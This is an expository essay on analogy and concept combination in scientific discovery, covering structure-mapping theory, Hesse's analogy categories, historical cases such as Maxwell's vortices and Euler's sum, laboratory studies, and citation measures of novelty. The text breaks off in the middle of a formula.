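# Analogy and Concept Combination in Scientific Discovery by Machines

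## What are analogy and concept combination?

An analogy compares two situations whose parts are related in the same way, whether or not the parts look alike. Concept combination joins two or more existing concepts, methods or findings into one new idea. Both have long been regarded as sources of scientific discovery. The chemist Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that analogy had contributed to every discovery that was not accidental. Paul Bartha quotes the remark in *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) but thinks Priestley may have exaggerated.

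Attempts to give machines the same ability began in the mid-1960s. Walter Reitman's program Argus, probably the first according to *The Computational Modeling of Analogy-Making* (French, 2002), answered puzzles such as "bear is to pig as chair is to what?" by choosing from four words. Researchers now focus on how far language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, can apply an idea from one field to another or combine ideas that people had kept separate.

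### Water and heat

Suppose a full beaker and a nearly empty vial stand side by side, joined by a pipe near the bottom. The pressure in the beaker is higher, so water runs through the pipe into the vial until the pressures match. Now suppose one end of a metal bar sits in a cup of hot coffee and an ice cube is pressed against the other end. The coffee is hotter than the ice, and heat travels along the bar.

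Someone who understands the vessels can use them to think about the coffee. The familiar situation is then the *source* of the analogy and the less familiar one is the *target*. (Many psychologists say "base" instead of source.) The *mapping* is the set of correspondences between them:

| Water (source) | Heat (target) |
|---|---|
| water | heat |
| beaker | coffee |
| vial | ice cube |
| pipe | metal bar |
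| pressure | temperature |
| the difference in pressure causes the flow | the difference in temperature causes the flow |

The two columns share the way their parts connect, which is called *relational similarity*, even though the vial does not look like the ice cube and pressure does not feel like temperature. *Surface similarity* is likeness in the objects, words or topics themselves, and here it is misleading. Water and coffee are both liquids, so a person matching by looks would pair them, but in the mapping that works, the coffee corresponds to the beaker.

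People who understand an analogy mostly ignore surface similarities without effort. In an example from Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), a bright student who reads that a cell is like a factory may well guess that a cell takes in resources to keep itself running and to make products, but does not conclude that it contains bricks and steel. Knowing the subject helps a good deal. According to The SAGE Encyclopedia of Lifespan Human Development (2018), undergraduates new to physics sort problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on inclined planes, while expert physicists sort them by the principle that solves them.

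A *near analogy* holds within one field or between close fields, and a *far analogy* holds between distant ones. A surgeon who treats a stomach tumour by recalling a brain tumour uses a near analogy, while one who gets the same idea from a military campaign uses a far one. The difference is a matter of degree. An analogy between water and heat, which are separate topics within physics, falls somewhere in the middle.

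### The stages of analogical transfer

*Analogical transfer* is the use of a mapping to carry a solution, method or hypothesis from source to target. Researchers divide it into slightly different sets of stages. French lists four: recognising a source, working out the mapping, transferring information and learning from the outcome. With David Chalmers and Douglas Hofstadter, he also argues for an earlier stage in which the thinker builds a description of the situation. Most accounts fit into five stages.

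**Representation.** The thinker first needs a description of the target. Describing it as "two bodies at different temperatures with a conductor between them" provides almost everything needed to find an analogy, while "a cup of brown liquid and some ice" provides nothing useful.

**Retrieval.** Next, a possible source has to come to mind or turn up in a search. Experiments suggest that people find this stage the hardest. Holyoak (2005), in *Analogy*, describes the best-known ones, which he ran with Mary Gick in 1980. College students had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they add up only at the tumour. About 10% of students found it unaided. Other students had first read a story about a general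 who splits an army into small groups and sends them down several roads to meet at a fortress. About 20% of these found the solution. When the experimenters then hinted that one of the earlier stories might help, the figure rose to about 75%, so most of the students could use the story but few had thought of it themselves.

Much of the difficulty in recalling a useful analogy comes from the distance between its subject and that of the problem. Mark Keane tested people one to three days after they had read a source story, and 88% recalled it when it was about a surgeon and a brain tumour, compared with 12% when it was about the general. Once Keane pointed them to the story, about 86% solved the problem in either case.

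Critics objected that people in laboratories have no reason to care about the stories, and that people produce plenty of analogies when they want to persuade someone. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, cites a later study that addressed this objection by using popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When asked for a persuasive analogy, 70% drew on the film if the new situation resembled it on the surface, and 30% did if only the relations matched. Retrieving distant analogies is therefore uncommon but does occur, and expertise in a field makes it more likely.

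**Mapping.** The thinker then matches items in the source with items in the target. Each item may have only one partner, so if the coffee corresponds to the beaker, it cannot also correspond to the water. The matches must also be consistent, so pairing "greater pressure" with "greater temperature" requires pairing the beaker with the coffee and the vial with the ice. When several mappings are possible, people tend to prefer the one that carries over a connected system of relations. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, named this preference systematicity.

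**Inference.** Once the source and target are matched, the source usually has some feature, connected to the matched part, that has no counterpart yet in the target. Copying that feature to the target gives a *candidate inference*. Water stops flowing when the pressures are equal, so perhaps heat stops flowing when the temperatures are equal. A wider pipe carries more water per second, so perhaps a thicker bar carries more heat. Both inferences are right, but it would be wrong to infer that heat, like water, is a substance whose total amount never changes.

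**Evaluation.** The first four stages could not have separated the good guesses from the bad one. By Gentner's three tests, an inference should fit the mapping consistently, not contradict what is already known about the target, and, if the thinker has a goal, bear on that goal. An inference can pass all three and still be false. French recounts that on his first visit to a European bathroom, in 1973, he mapped the sink to an American sink, the towel rack to a towel rack, and the bathtub, roughly, to a bathtub. He took the remaining porcelain object, which had a drain and running water, to be the toilet and used it as one. It was a bidet. His mapping was orderly, but he lacked a fact about European houses.

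A successful transfer can also give the thinker a general pattern, or schema, because comparing two cases makes their common structure easier to see. Holyoak gives the example of Darwin, whose comparison of plant and animal breeding with natural selection eventually led to an abstract idea of selection that researchers later used in economics and artificial intelligence.

### What an analogy offers for testing

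The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), worked out the vocabulary that philosophers still use for analogies in science. She put the source and target in two columns. *Horizontal* relations are the similarities and differences between the columns, and *vertical* relations are the connections, usually causal, within each column.

Using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes, Hesse then sorted the properties of the two things into three groups. Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann illustrate them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* by comparing a gas to a collection of billiard balls. The *positive analogy* consists of the properties the two are known to share, such as mass. The *negative analogy* consists of the properties they are known not to share, such as colour, which balls have and molecules do not. The *neutral analogy*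 gives scientists something to test, because it consists of whatever nobody has yet settled, such as whether molecules scatter off one another as balls of the same cross-section would.

Benjamin Franklin's reasoning about lightning in 1749 follows this pattern. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He knew that sharp points attracted the laboratory fluid, but not whether they attracted lightning. Since the two agreed in every property that anyone could compare, he thought it probable that they shared this one too, and called for an experiment to test it.

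Conservation, the wrong guess about heat, also began as a neutral property. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, physicists found that heat moves from hotter regions to colder ones much as a fluid would, and inferred that heat is a substance whose quantity never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and mechanical work convert into each other, as John Norton recounts in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Conservation then became a negative property. Hesse considered this enough to make the analogy unacceptable, because conservation is so central to the theory of fluids. The equations for heat flow nevertheless have the same form as equations for fluid flow.

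Counting similarities does not show in advance which neutral properties will turn out to be shared. Sharing logical rules is not enough either, as an example Bartha borrows from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. "Has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments, but swans of one colour flocking together gives no reason to expect equal line segments to cluster. Hesse instead required a causal link between the shared properties and the new one. That would rule out Franklin's analogy, since he knew of no such link, and every analogy in mathematics, which has no causal relations.

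Bartha's conditions are looser. The source must contain a clear connection, which may be a cause, a correlation or a proof, and there must be no known difference in the target that would break it. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge this guess, Bartha would identify what the proof for rectangles relies on and ask whether any of it fails in three dimensions. Norton doubts that even these conditions can serve as a general rule, since he thinks the strength of each analogy depends on particular facts about its subject. On either view, a good analogy can help discovery by giving a reason to take a hypothesis seriously, but someone still has to test it.

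Hesse also distinguished material from formal analogies. A *material analogy* rests on likenesses that people could notice before they had a theory, such as those between echoes and reflections, loudness and brightness, or pitch and colour. A *formal analogy* holds when the same mathematics describes both cases. A swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit obey the same equation, as do current in a wire and an idealised fluid in a pipe. Ohm's law is Δv = iR, where Δv is the voltage difference, i the current and R a constant resistance. Poiseuille's law for the pipe is Δp = Qk, where Δp is the pressure difference, Q the volume of fluid that passes each second and k a constant. Relabelling the symbols turns the first law into the second, so any mathematical result derived from one also applies to the other.

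Hesse distrusted formal analogies and thought them useless for prediction when the corresponding terms had nothing else in common. Bartha and Norton disagree, and the historical record seems to support them. Priestley noticed that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical force inside it, just as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravity inside it. He correctly suggested that electrical force, like gravity, must weaken with the square of the distance. Formal analogies are also the only kind available in mathematics.

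### Concept combination

The standard definition of creativity, from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), is the ability to produce ideas that are both novel and valuable. Boden distinguishes three forms. *Exploratory* creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, as most scientists do most of the time. *Transformational* creativity changes one of the style's basic rules. Her example is August Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, when chemists had thought of organic molecules as strings of carbon atoms. *Combinational* creativity makes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, which is what people usually mean by combining concepts.

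Boden also separates ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. A program that works out a law physicists have known for three centuries may be creative in the first sense but not the second.

Novelty alone comes cheap, since a computer can put random pairs of concepts side by side for ever. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can Computer Models Help Us to Understand Human Creativity?* (2010), Boden compares that to shaking marbles in a bag. A combination makes sense only if some intelligible path leads from one idea to the other. The path need not be a likeness. One of her examples is a program called JAPE, which writes punning riddles: what do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive. Trains and depression have nothing in common, and the sound of a word connects them. (Cognitive scientists also study conceptual blending, in which two ideas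 fuse into a single imagined scene.)

Boden treats analogy as the kind of combination that exploits shared structure, and in science analogy and combination often occur together. When eighteenth-century physicists tried Newton's methods for gravity on electricity, they drew an analogy between masses and charges and also combined a method with a subject it had not been applied to before.

Analogy and concept combination can each occur without the other. A teacher who explains electric current by comparing it with water uses an analogy but combines no concepts that earlier teachers had not already combined. Radiocarbon dating combines concepts without an analogy, because it uses the steady decay of an isotope to find the age of a bone without requiring any similarity between the two. To check an analogy, one can ask whether the mapping holds and which inferences survive a test. A combination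 like radiocarbon dating has no mapping to examine, so one can only ask whether the parts work together.

### Language models and embeddings

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve these predictions. Developers often train the model further to solve problems and to use tools such as search engines or programming environments.

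An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that represents a word or a longer text. The numbers act as coordinates, and a neural network assigns them so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A common measure of closeness for two embeddings **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them, (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|), which is near 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. This makes it quick to search millions of papers for the ones nearest to a given problem. But texts often count as similar because they share a topic, so a page about cooling coffee will probably lie much closer to a page about brewing coffee than to one about water levelling out between two vessels.

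## Did analogies really produce the discoveries credited to them?

Priestley's claim that analogy contributed to every discovery that was not accidental is hard to check, because most accounts of a discovery come from people who already know how it ended. Scientists tidy their recollections, teachers choose the comparison that students will grasp fastest, and hardly anyone retells an analogy that led nowhere. The word "discovery" is also ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, it can mean anything from a moment of insight to a whole successful inquiry, and an analogy may contribute to one but not the other.

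Papers, letters and notebooks from the time are the best evidence. We can sometimes tell from them whether a scientist had the analogy before the result, and whether the result depended on it.

### Rutherford's "solar system"

Ernest Rutherford's May 1911 paper does not propose that electrons orbit the centre of the atom as planets orbit the Sun, although *May, 1911*, on the American Physical Society's website, repeats the popular story that he proposed this.

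Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, working in Rutherford's laboratory, had fired alpha particles (helium atoms without their electrons) at thin gold foil. About 1 in 20,000 turned through an average angle of 90 degrees. On J. J. Thomson's model, in which positive electricity fills the atom evenly, a deflection that large could only be the sum of many small ones. Rutherford (1911), in *The Scattering of α and β Particles by Matter*, argued that such a sum was far too improbable and that a single encounter must be responsible. He then calculated what the atom would need to contain. An alpha particle of mass m, speed u and charge E, heading straight for a central charge Ne, stops at the distance b where its energy of motion has all gone into working against the repulsion:

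½mu² = NeE/b, so b = 2NeE/(mu²)

For a central charge of 100 units, b is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹² cm, roughly 1/3000 of the radius of an atom, so the charge had to be concentrated in a tiny region. Rutherford also calculated that the number of particles bouncing back from a thick metal plate should be proportional to the atomic weight to the power 3/2. In Geiger and Marsden's data for eight metals, from aluminium to lead, the ratio of the number of particles to that power of the atomic weight stayed between 208 and 250.

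Rutherford's paper has no orbiting electrons. He spread the negative charge evenly through a sphere, set aside the question of whether such an atom would be stable, and left open whether the centre was positive or negative. He mentioned the Japanese physicist Hantaro Nagaoka's "Saturnian" atom, with its rings of electrons, only on the last page. The historian Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, concludes that Nagaoka's model did not motivate Rutherford's work, and that Rutherford was presenting a theory of scattering more than a model of the atom. But the planetary picture was available to him, since Jean Perrin had suggested one in 1901, as Wróblewski recounts.

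Astronomy did help Rutherford calculate the alpha particle's path. He considered a negative centre, which, as AIP's *Alpha Particles and the Atom* explains, would swing the particle round and back as the Sun does a comet. He calculated the path as a hyperbola, a curve long familiar from the study of comets, and noted that the deflection is the same whether the centre attracts or repels. This is what Hesse called a formal analogy. It concerned the projectile, though, and the evidence for a concentrated charge came from the scattering. In a later recollection quoted in ANS's *Lord Rutherford and the Atomic Pudding*, Rutherford also said that the idea of a concentrated charge came to him after the calculations.

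In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, electrons orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun. The comparison fails because, according to the electrical theory of the time, a circling electron radiates energy and spirals into the nucleus. Bohr had to postulate special states in which it does neither.

### Maxwell's vortices

James Clerk Maxwell made his comparisons in the papers where he developed his theory of electricity and magnetism, so the evidence in his case is much stronger. In 1856 he compared lines of force to the flow of an imaginary fluid, mainly as an aid to clear thinking. In *On Physical Lines of Force* (1861–62) he described a mechanical model.

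Michael Faraday had described magnetic lines of force as pulling along their length and pushing each other apart sideways. A spinning column of fluid behaves like this, because rotation makes it widen and shorten along its axis. Maxwell therefore imagined space filled with tiny vortices spinning around the lines of force. But neighbouring vortices that spin the same way rub against each other, because their touching surfaces move in opposite directions. Engineers put an idle wheel between two gears to make them turn the same way, and Maxwell put a layer of small particles between the vortices. *Maxwell, Boltzmann, and Hertz on Models and Analogies in Physics* (Howard, 2012) quotes Maxwell as saying that the movement of these particles represented an electric current. If one vortex speeds up, it pushes the particles beside it, which corresponds to a changing magnetic field driving a current.

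The next step produced something new. According to Nappo (2021), in *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies*, Maxwell argued, partly for mechanical reasons, that the material must be elastic, somewhere between rigid and fluid. In an elastic material an electric force can shift the particles slightly even where no current can flow, and while the force is changing, that shift is itself a small current. Maxwell added it to Ampère's law, which relates a current to the magnetism around it. In modern notation,

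∇ × H = J became ∇ × H = J + ∂D/∂t

where H is the magnetic field, J the density of the current and D the electric displacement. The new term means that a changing electric field produces magnetism just as a current does.

Elastic materials also carry waves. From electrical measurements by Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch, Maxwell calculated that waves in his medium would travel at about 310,700 km per second. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light at about 314,900. Maxwell concluded that light was a wave in the same medium.

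Maxwell was already thinking about light when he introduced the elasticity, since he noted there that the wave theory of light called for an elastic medium. However, he told William Thomson in a letter of December 1861 that he had worked out the equations before suspecting that the speed they gave was close to the speed of light, so he apparently did not design the model to produce that match. The displacement current, at least in the published argument, follows from a property of the mechanical model.

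It is less clear that Maxwell carried an idea from one field to another. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Nancy Nersessian has argued that he used "generic modeling", keeping only the features that the mechanical and electrical systems had in common. According to Davies (1999), the main conclusion of this work is that Maxwell's final laws will not map back onto the mechanical systems he used to construct them. On this account, Maxwell assembled a source from fluids, gears and elastic solids rather than retrieving a ready-made one, and he altered it whenever it conflicted with what he knew about electricity. *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice* (Nersessian, 2015) draws on studies of present-day and historical scientists to develop Hesse's ideas about how science changes.

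By 1865 Maxwell had dropped the vortices. He derived his equations from general principles of energy and motion, and used a much simpler device, a weighted flywheel geared to two cranks, to explain how one current induces another. *How fictional models shape science* (Morrison, 2014) treats the vortex medium as a fiction that nonetheless shaped physics. Physicists no longer believe in the medium, but they still use the displacement current.

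### Darwin, breeders and Malthus

Charles Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with domestic animals, especially pigeons. A breeder who lets only the birds with the fullest tails reproduce will get a fantail after many generations. Darwin argued that animals in the wild have more young than can survive, that those with a slight advantage leave more offspring, and that the population changes in a similar way. In his autobiography he said he had recognised early on that selection was the key to the breeders' success, but could not see how it applied in nature until he happened to read Thomas Malthus on population.

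Darwin's notebooks only partly support this. He read Malthus on 28 September 1838, and in his entry he compared the pressure of population to a hundred thousand wedges forcing adapted structures into the gaps in nature. The entry does not mention breeders. He spelled out the parallel with breeding about two months later, calling it "a beautiful part of my theory". But in spring 1838 he had read a pamphlet by the breeder John Sebright, who remarked that a severe winter, by killing weak animals, does as much good as skilful selection. Darwin praised the pamphlet in his notes. He had therefore come across the analogy before he read Malthus, but it is unclear from the notebooks whether he was using it when he had the idea of natural selection.

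Alfred Russel Wallace's work is the nearest thing to a control experiment for Darwin's breeding analogy. Wallace arrived at natural selection independently in 1858 and, like Darwin, credited Malthus. But he rejected the comparison with breeding in his essay, arguing that domestic animals are no guide to what happens in the wild because domestic breeds tend to revert when people stop looking after them. The analogy was therefore unnecessary for finding the theory, though it may have helped Darwin find it and certainly helped him explain and defend it.

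Malthus has a better claim, since Darwin and Wallace both cited him. Their use of his work is closer to concept combination than to analogy, because they joined his principle of population to what they knew about variation and inheritance. The principle was also closer to biology than the usual story suggests. Malthus wrote about people, but in the first chapter of the edition Darwin read, he quoted Benjamin Franklin's remark that only crowding and competition for food limit the multiplication of plants and animals.

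### Euler's infinite polynomial

Mathematics offers a cleaner case, since a proof eventually settles whether the inference was right. In the seventeenth century mathematicians began looking for the exact value of

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

where each term is 1/n². The sum approaches its limit slowly, and the first thousand terms give only 1.6439. In the early 1730s Leonhard Euler found a quicker way of computing it and got 1.644934, but that did not reveal what the number was. He found out in 1735 by treating a function as if it were a polynomial.

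The source of the analogy is a fact about ordinary polynomials. If a polynomial equals 1 at x = 0 and its roots (the values of x where it equals zero) are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, then

P(x) = (1 − x/a₁)(1 − x/a₂) … (1 − x/aₙ)

With roots 2 and 3, for example, (1 − x/2)(1 − x/3) = 1 − (1/2 + 1/3)x + x²/6. The coefficient of x is minus the sum of the reciprocals of the roots, so anyone who knows the coefficients can find that sum.

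The target is the function sin x / x. Its series looks like a polynomial that never ends:

sin x / x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

It equals 1 at x = 0, and its roots are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler assumed that it factors as a polynomial would. The factors for π and −π multiply to 1 − x²/π², those for 2π and −2π to 1 − x²/4π², and therefore

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²) …

Multiplying out the right-hand side, the coefficient of x² is −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). On the left it is −1/6. Setting them equal gives

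1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6

which is about 1.644934, the number Euler already had.

Euler checked his method in more than one way. Applied to 1 − sin x, it gives 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4, which Gottfried Leibniz had found decades earlier. Comparing the coefficients of x⁴ in the product for (sin x)/x gives π⁴/90, about 1.082323, for the sum of 1/n⁴, and adding up the terms directly confirms this value.

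Euler needed these checks because the inference can fail. The function e^(x²) · sin x / x also equals 1 at x = 0 and has exactly the same roots, but its coefficient of x² is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6. Euler's reasoning would then make the sum of 1/n² equal to −5π²/6, which is impossible because every term is positive. The inference fails because a function with infinitely many roots, unlike a polynomial, is not determined by its roots and its value at 0. Some of Euler's contemporaries also worried that sin x might have additional complex roots.

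By the early 1740s Euler had a second proof that avoided the infinite polynomial. In 1876 Karl Weierstrass published a general theorem on factoring functions of this kind, including the exponential factors that Euler's analogy left out. The analogy almost certainly produced this discovery, because Euler used it in the argument itself, he had no other way to reach the answer at the time, and the transfer was between two neighbouring parts of mathematics.

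### Neptune and Vulcan

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used the same reasoning on two planets and was right about only one. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit predicted by Newton's law of gravity. Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

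In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and it was moving about 38 arcseconds a century faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault then reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited him and believed the report, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, often during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.

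In November 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for the discrepancy with general relativity, which adds a small extra turn to each orbit:

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's long axis, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 43 arcseconds a century, which matched the best measurements available by then, so there was no remaining discrepancy for Vulcan to explain.

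The inference to Vulcan looked nearly as good as the inference to Neptune. Source and target were both planets, and the analogy rested on a well-understood cause, as Hesse required. Bartha's test is to check for known differences that would break the connection. It would have turned up one warning, which Le Verrier himself noticed, that a planet large enough to disturb Mercury ought to be visible during a total eclipse. A history that includes Neptune and leaves out Vulcan will make this kind of reasoning look more reliable than it is. Measuring its reliability would require a record of such inferences kept before their results were known.

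### Analogies in working laboratories

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar collected a record of that sort in the 1990s. *How scientists think* describes the year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at a US university, where he recorded weekly meetings, interviewed scientists before and after them, and read grant proposals and drafts. To study analogy, two coders independently went through 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. They counted an analogy only when a speaker used one piece of knowledge to explain or change another, not when a speaker merely said that X was like Y.

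They found 99 analogies, between 2 and 14 per meeting. The scientists used them for four purposes:

| Purpose | Source in the same organism | Source in another organism | Source outside biology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain something | 23 | 20 | 2 | 45 |
| Form a hypothesis | 3 | 20 | 0 | 23 |
| Design an experiment | 9 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| Fix an experiment | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 57 | 2 | 99 |

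In one of the two analogies from outside biology, a scientist compared a method for copying DNA to a monkey that will eventually type Shakespeare, to explain that a faint positive result could be chance.

The scientists had an advantage over the students who failed to connect the general's story with the tumour. For 31 of the 57 analogies to other organisms, they had searched a database for genes with a similar sequence. If a gene in the malaria parasite resembles a clam gene whose function is known, it may well have the same function. When the analogy was to the same organism, the scientists usually recalled a particular case, most often an earlier experiment in their own laboratory.

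Dunbar also happened to record a meeting at which a group made a discovery. A postdoctoral researcher had expected the immune cells that cause one disease to go to the heart, and those that cause another to go to the joints, but had found both types in both places. The group split what they had thought was a single mechanism into two, one that lets the cells into an organ and another that starts the disease there. They used several analogies along the way, all biological. When Dunbar asked the postdoc a week, a month, three months and nine months later how the discovery had come about, the postdoc never mentioned the analogies.

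This may explain why the historical record favours distant analogies. People forget the modest analogies that help them think, while vivid ones survive because they work well in lectures. In 1890, 25 years after publishing the ring structure of benzene, August Kekulé told the story of the snake biting its own tail. Dunbar cites work arguing that the snake played no part in the discovery.

Distant analogies may still matter despite Dunbar's figures. The laboratories all worked in biology, which has an unusually good tool for finding close analogues. The sample is also small: if one in ten hypothesis-forming analogies came from outside biology, a sample of 23 would still contain none about 9% of the time. "Another organism" is a broad category too, since a clam is quite different from a malaria parasite. Chan and Schunn (2014) describe a line of theory, going back to Arthur Koestler in 1964,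 that distant analogies are valuable because they let people jump to ideas they could not reach in small steps. Such jumps might be rare but important, which is easier to investigate with citation data on many papers than with 16 meetings. But Dunbar notes that even Holyoak and Thagard's list of the most important scientific analogies of the past 2,000 years contains very few distant ones.

### Two hundred combinations

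The philosopher Paul Thagard (1997), in *Coherent and Creative Conceptual Combinations*, distinguished mundane combinations, such as "blue car", from creative ones, such as "sound wave" and "natural selection". He later proposed that all creativity comes from combining mental representations, and called this the combinatorial conjecture. He and Terrence Stewart suggested that neurons might do this through convolution, an operation that merges two lists of numbers into one. De Pasquale and Poirier (2016), in *Convolution and modal representations in Thagard and Stewart's neural theory of creativity*, criticise that part of the theory.

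In 2012 Thagard tested the conjecture on 100 great discoveries and 100 great inventions from two popular books. For each, he tried to identify the existing concepts, images or other representations that its originators had combined. The psychologist Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, reports that Thagard could do this for all 200.

It is hard to see what could have counted as an exception to this perfect score, because almost any idea that can be put into a sentence involves at least two concepts. Rutherford's nucleus joins "atom" with "concentrated charge". Failed ideas also join concepts. Vulcan joins "planet" with "inside Mercury's orbit", and the discarded theory of heat joins "heat" with "conserved fluid". Books of great discoveries leave out such failures, so the tally cannot show that combination is more common among good ideas than among bad ones.

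The result also depends on how broadly one defines combination. Simonton counts Einstein's special theory of relativity as a combination, though Boden's scheme might class it as exploratory or transformational. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) classes relativity as transformational, along with the Copernican shift and non-Euclidean geometry. If Thagard's definition of combination had excluded such cases, he would have found exceptions.

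Simonton thinks the combinatorial view is right but agrees that people usually state it too loosely to explain anything. His remedy is a formula for how creative a combination is for the person who makes it:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

All the quantities run from 0 to 1. The probability that the person would think of the combination straight away is p, its eventual usefulness is u, and v is how much the person knew in advance about that usefulness. A combination with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.32. Because the terms multiply, a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero, so an ingenious but useless idea, such as a perpetual motion machine, scores 0.

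The formula does separate natural selection from a blue car. But u is the *final* usefulness, so nobody can calculate c until the idea has been tested. A historian who already knows the outcome can also easily set p and v too low. A fairer version of Thagard's test would mix failed ideas with successful ones and give them to coders who did not know which had succeeded.

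## Do unusual combinations of ideas lead to more influential science?

Thagard looked for combinations only in celebrated successes. Citation databases also cover millions of ordinary papers, so researchers can score how unusual each paper's mix of sources is and count how often later papers cite it.

### Scoring a combination

The most common method treats the journals in a paper's reference list as stand-ins for the ideas it combines. Suppose that 10,000 papers come out in one year, of which 1,000 cite journal A and 400 cite journal B. If the two journals had nothing to do with each other, about a tenth of the papers citing B would also cite A, so 40 papers would cite both. Chance would move that number up or down, typically by about 6 (one standard deviation). If only 10 papers actually cite both, then

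z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation = (10 − 40) / 6 = −5

If 100 papers cite both, z is +10. A negative score marks an unusual pair and a positive score a conventional one.

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, calculated such scores for 17.9 million papers in the Web of Science, a citation database. They found the expected numbers with a program that randomly swapped citations between papers, while keeping the number of citations that each paper made and received. In 1980 the journal pair *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* scored 21.55, and the pair *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* scored −17.67.

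The score depends on the amount of data as well as on how unusual the pair is. If every number in the example were ten times as large, z would be about −16, though A and B would be no further apart. An unusual pair can also come from within one discipline, and many interdisciplinary pairs are not unusual. In the 1990s, only 40.1% of interdisciplinary journal pairs scored below zero. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* points out, for instance, that condensed matter physics overlaps with materials science, so combining them is nothing new.

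### Mostly conventional, with a few odd pairs

Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper with two numbers. The median z-score of its journal pairs shows how conventional the paper is overall. The 10th percentile, the score that a tenth of its pairs fall below, shows whether it has an unusual fringe. They then counted "hits", meaning papers in the top 5% by citations over eight years. For papers published from 1990 to 2000, the hit rates were:

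| | 10th percentile below zero (some unusual pairs) | 10th percentile above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Median in the upper half (more conventional) | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Median in the lower half (less conventional) | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The best group contained about 7% of papers and produced hits at nearly twice the background rate of 5%. Still, ten out of eleven papers in the group were not hits. The pattern held in other decades and, broadly, across fields. Even the "less conventional" papers were fairly conventional, since fewer than 3% of papers in the 1990s had a median below zero.

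Papers with unusual pairs still did better when Uzzi and colleagues compared papers with similar numbers of authors and allowed for differences between fields. Team size could otherwise have explained the result, because papers with three or more authors had unusual pairs more often than papers by one author (49.7% against 36.1%), and larger teams usually get more citations.

### Late recognition and higher risk

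Eight years may be too short to judge the most novel papers. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) measured novelty by looking for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Their measure also accounts for how hard each pair was to join, judged by whether papers tend to cite the two journals alongside the same other journals (*A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers*, 2025). They found that novel research gains recognition late, so *NoveltyScope* (2026) warns against judging it by early citations.

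Unusual combinations are also riskier. Lee Fleming found in his work on patents that inventions made from unfamiliar combinations were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more. Melissa Schilling and Elad Green, quoted in *International Research Collaboration* (2018), also link atypical combinations to more variable performance.

Unfamiliar combinations can produce more great successes than familiar ones, even if they are less useful on average, because their usefulness varies more. Suppose that the usefulness of inventions follows a bell curve, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 for familiar combinations, and an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 6 for unfamiliar ones. About 1 in 44 unfamiliar combinations would score above 20, compared with about 1 in 2,300 familiar ones. Unfamiliar combinations would look far better in a study that counted only scores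 above 20, but someone who needs an invention that works would still do better, on average, with a familiar one.

### Surprising combinations and outsiders

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, scored whole combinations instead of pairs. They used 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Their model gives each keyword i a popularity r and a set of weights θ, which show how strongly it belongs to each of several hidden topics d. The expected frequency of a combination is

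λ = Σ_d (Π_i θ_id) × Π_i r_i

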